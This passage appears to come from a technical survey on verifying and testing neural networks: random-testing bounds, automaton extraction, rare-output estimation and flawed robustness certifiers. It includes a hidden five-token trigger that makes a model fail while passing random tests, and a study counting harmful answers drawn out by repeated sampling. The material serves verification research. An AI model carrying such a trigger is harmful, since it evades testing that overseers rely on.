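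A string of 200 binary symbols has at most about 600 neighbours, so this search was able to check them all. Most searches cover only a tiny part of their space, so finding nothing does not prove that there is nothing to find. Suppose a model reads five tokens and outputs ReLU(c − 4), where c is the number of positions at which they match a secret sequence. The output is 1 if all five tokens match and 0 otherwise, so it does not show a search's progress, even when four tokens are right.

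The starting point of a search affects its result even in small problems. Humphries and Midgley searched for the largest difference between two runs of a single Mamba state value. At 300 steps or more, searches from 64 random starting points came within 0.4% of the largest difference they could construct by hand, and searches that started close to that construction came within 0.01%. They had no such construction for a whole Mamba block, so weak attacks may account for part of the wide gap between the attack results and their certificate.

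### What random tests can prove

Random testing draws inputs from a fixed distribution and runs the model on each. If the model fails on a share p of that distribution, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000 this is 0.0497, so 3,000 tests with no failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, n tests with no failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

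The 95% describes the test procedure, which a model that fails on more than 0.1% of inputs has at most a 5% chance of passing. The formula also requires fresh tests, so it doesn't apply if a developer repairs the model after each failure and reruns the same 3,000 inputs.

More generally, if ln(1/γ)/ε draws produce no failures, a failure rate of ε can be ruled out with a chance γ of being wrong. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses this rule with an extra term for repeated tests. But its printed algorithm for plain random testing uses ln(2/ε)/(2γ²) draws, with ε and γ swapped. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, that gives only 1,520 draws, and a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass with a probability of 22%. With the symbols in the right order, the formula gives 1.8 million draws, because it is meant to estimate any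 failure rate to within ε, which is harder than ruling one out. The swap did not affect the paper's experiments, which set both ε and γ to 0.0005.

Random testing is very unlikely to find the secret sequence above. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random five-token text matches it with a probability of (1/50,000)^5, or about 3 × 10^(−24). At a billion tests per second, the first match would take about ten million years on average. The model will pass 3,000 random tests, and the conclusion that it fails on less than 0.1% of random texts is true, but anyone who knows the sequence can still make it fail every time.

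The bound holds for one input distribution, and an adversary can choose another. If a new distribution makes no text more than R times as likely as the old one did, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of R. If a change of users makes some texts up to ten times as common, the bound therefore rises from 0.1% to 1%. For an adversary who always sends the secret sequence, R is about 3 × 10^23, and the bound is far above 100%.

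Text generators add randomness because they can answer the same prompt differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five transformer language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

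A second model judged the answers, and its mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would mark about 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

### Learning an automaton from the network

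Model checkers can decide questions about a finite automaton exactly and for inputs of every length. Some researchers therefore extract an automaton that imitates a recurrent network and verify the automaton instead.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues build theirs with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* asks the network whether it accepts particular words until the answers determine a candidate automaton. The method then repeats these steps:

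1. A model checker looks for a word that the candidate accepts and the specification forbids.
2. If it finds one, the network reads the word. If the network accepts it too, the word is a real violation and the search ends. If not, the candidate was wrong, and L* uses the word to improve it.
3. If the model checker finds no such word, the program draws random words and looks for one that the network accepts and the candidate rejects. Any such word goes back to L*. If there is none, the program answers "property satisfied".

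The model checker is exact, but the program compares the network with each candidate automaton by random testing. A "satisfied" result therefore carries the same guarantee as random testing on the same distribution of words. The automaton only makes violations easier to find. Each new candidate could pass the test by luck, so the program halves the allowed chance of error from one test to the next, which keeps the total chance of error below γ.

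For the experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states and trained an LSTM to imitate each. They then made 138 specifications by letting the original automata accept more words, so that a network without mistakes would satisfy all of them. Each method had ten minutes per specification:

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of the violating input | Average number of network runs |
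|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most violations, but its examples were ten times as long as those found by checking during learning, and short examples are easier to interpret. One short example was the word a, b, c, e, e. In the automaton, its first four letters form a loop that returns to the starting state. The network wrongly accepted the word with this loop repeated any number of times from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found loops that repeatedly produced violations in this way for 81 of the 109 examples.

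Even a very crude automaton can help find violations. In a second experiment, seven networks classified sequences of people as possible or impossible chains of contacts in an epidemic. For each network, an automaton with only two states was enough to suggest an impossible chain of two people, and running the network confirmed that it wrongly accepted that chain.

Automata are much less reliable for showing that a model is safe than for finding violations. The small model with three fractional bits has 17 reachable states from 0 to 2, and only 2 is a violation. Suppose an extraction method groups all states from 1.5 upwards into one automaton state. If it labels the group "violating" because it contains 2, the model checker returns the input 1, 1 as a violation. Running the model on that input exposes the false alarm, because the state only reaches 1.5. If the method instead labels the group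 by majority, the automaton has no violating state, so the model checker finds it safe and misses the real violation, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Wang and colleagues extracted automata by grouping hidden states with a standard clustering method and keeping only the more frequent transitions between groups. They tried 130 combinations of starting state and number of groups for each network and language. For second-order networks, which multiply the state by the input, this produced exactly the right automaton in 75% of trials on average, and in 50% for the hardest language. Extraction was less reliable for the other networks. One network trained with four mislabelled strings was still 99% accurate, but the automaton extracted from it agreed with it on only 40% of the test strings, so a proof about that automaton would be almost no evidence about the network.

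### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some rare failures matter even without an adversary. A model that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in a million will fail once a day on average. Confirming that rate by random testing would take three million runs without a failure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model gives a particular rare token the top score. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple distributions of random text. They ran each model 4.3 billion times per distribution to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

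Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and gives each hit the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The average weight over all draws, with misses counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the output's probability under p. In the earlier example of the five-token sequence, if q gives the secret token probability 1/2 at each position, about one draw in 32 matches, and each match has a weight of about 10^(−22). A thousand draws estimate the probability of 3 × 10^(−24) with a typical relative error of 18%.

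Importance sampling works only if the sampling distribution q gives enough probability to inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton build q from gradients, which amounts to an adversarial search for such inputs. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, even if the true probability is small but not zero.

Their other approach avoids the search. It splits the vector that the model computes just before its output scores into two parts that are uncorrelated across the 65,536 runs. Combining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the rare output. Suppose the output needs an extreme value in both parts and each extreme occurs once in 10,000 runs. The sample then contains about 6.5 of each, which makes about 43 combinations out of 4.3 billion, so the estimate is about 10^(−8).

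That answer assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The true probability is 10^(−4) if the extremes always occur together and zero if they never do.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search. If a model computed a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody could find an input with a given output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that output, 2^(−256). Such an estimate doesn't settle whether any allowed input produces that output, which is what a verifier has to determine.

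Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and texts. Their method writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, so that 10^(−8), for example, becomes the product of eight probabilities of 1/10. It starts with many internal vectors, keeps those that come closest to producing the rare token, makes altered copies of them and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. The altered vectors must remain typical of real text, so the method needs a formula for how such vectors are distributed. Errors in that formula caused some of the method's worst underestimates.

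The best method depends on how heavily underestimates count relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method did better than all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the combination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the combination method did best because its estimates tend to be too high. However, neither method guarantees that the true probability is below its estimate.

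Other methods estimate how often a model answers one particular prompt harmfully. Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal values that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model and correct for the change with importance weights. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities of about 10^(−4) from 500 answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model and regularly shift effort to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In principle, neither method depends on a particular architecture, so both should carry over to state-space models.

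The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked on their paper, wants to compute such probabilities from the weights without running the model at all. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach to feed-forward networks with random weights, tracking statistics of the units from layer to layer. Its theorem concerns the average over random weights as the layers become infinitely wide, so it gives no guarantee for a particular trained network.

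Even tiny trained recurrent networks have been harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* contains ReLU networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers fully understand the smallest of the three they studied. The largest has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and has 432 weights. They would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate of its accuracy from the weights that is as good as the one random sampling gives with the same amount of computation.

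### Verifiers with a stated chance of error

A verifier can also use sampling internally. Linear-bound propagation, described in the previous section, needs a range for the input of each ReLU unit, and wide ranges give loose bounds. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Interval arithmetic puts the network's output between −56 and 32, while the true range is −33 to about 18.9.

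Marzari and colleagues' tool runs the network on random inputs from the region it has to verify and estimates each unit's range from the values it sees. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 3,000 random inputs give 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the region gives a unit a value above the largest one seen. This guarantee doesn't limit how far values can exceed that maximum, so they add bounds from extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample.

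On image classifiers, the tool certified with at least 99% confidence changes up to 3.62 times as large as verifiers with a full guarantee could. Its improvement over two earlier probabilistic methods was up to 3.31 and 2.26 times.

A small example shows where the remaining risk lies. For five inputs between 0 and 1, let

u = ReLU(x_1 + … + x_5 − 4.9)

v = ReLU(100·u − 1)

The sum exceeds 4.9 on less than one ten-millionth of the region, so 100,000 random inputs will almost certainly all give u = 0. Every sampled value of 100·u − 1 is then −1, and a verifier that relies on the sample treats v as always 0, although v reaches 9. Extrapolation cannot recover that maximum from identical samples, so any guarantee about the largest value drawn from samples has to assume that values near the extremes behave regularly.

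An unrolled recurrent model has many units, and an error in the estimated range of any one could invalidate the proof. With 100 units and 100 steps, there are 10,000 ranges to estimate. Limiting the chance of error to one in a million for each range keeps the total chance at or below 1%. This takes only about three times as many samples as allowing a 1% chance for each range, because the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of one over the allowed chance of error.

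### Sound methods in unsound programs

A method that has been proven sound can still wrongly report "safe" if its implementation has a bug or rounds carelessly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several such errors in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier computes a bound L on how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than ε·L, no input change of size ε can alter the answer. For example, with a lead of 3 and L = 2, the answer is safe for changes smaller than 1.5.

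One bug affected models with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits without any protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The classifier's answers stayed the same, but the program computed values of L that were far too small. The program certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images.

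Another bug made the program certify any output with equal scores for all classes, at every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient search to find inputs that produce such outputs. A third problem was that very small weights made L round to exactly 0, so any lead seemed safe against changes of any size.

The method for estimating L was unsound even without bugs. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and measures how much the matrix stretches it. No vector stretches by more than the matrix's maximum, so the estimate can be too low and never too high. But a certificate needs an upper bound. For example, if a matrix triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, power iteration started from (0, 1) measures a stretch of 1 at every step, although the maximum is 3.

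Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks a program against a mathematical specification. Their specification lets the program certify an output only if every input within distance ε leads to the same class. The program computes upper limits for L and uses exact fractions, which rules out all the errors above. But the specification also describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

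Verifiers for recurrent models have the same weak points. Humphries and Midgley compute the intervals for their Mamba certificate in 32-bit arithmetic without outward rounding, which would round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The resulting rounding errors are tiny compared with the looseness of the certificate, but they would matter in a verifier with tight bounds. Humphries and Midgley tested the Python code that computes the intervals but did not verify it.

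A verifier can write down a proof that a much simpler program checks, so the verifier itself doesn't have to be verified. For three steps of the small model, the proof is the list 1, 1/2, 1/4. Multiplying the limits on x_3, x_2 and x_1 by these factors and adding the results gives the bound h_3 ≤ 1.75 from the section on SMT solvers. The checker needs only exact multiplication and addition, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the numbers or whether it rounded on the way. If the verifier splits into cases, the proof contains one list for every branch, so it can become as long as the search.

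Marabou can produce proofs of this kind for ReLU networks. The checker confirms that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the deployed model. Humphries and Midgley also cite TorchLean, a 2026 project that uses the proof assistant Lean to check proofs about unrolled recurrent computation.
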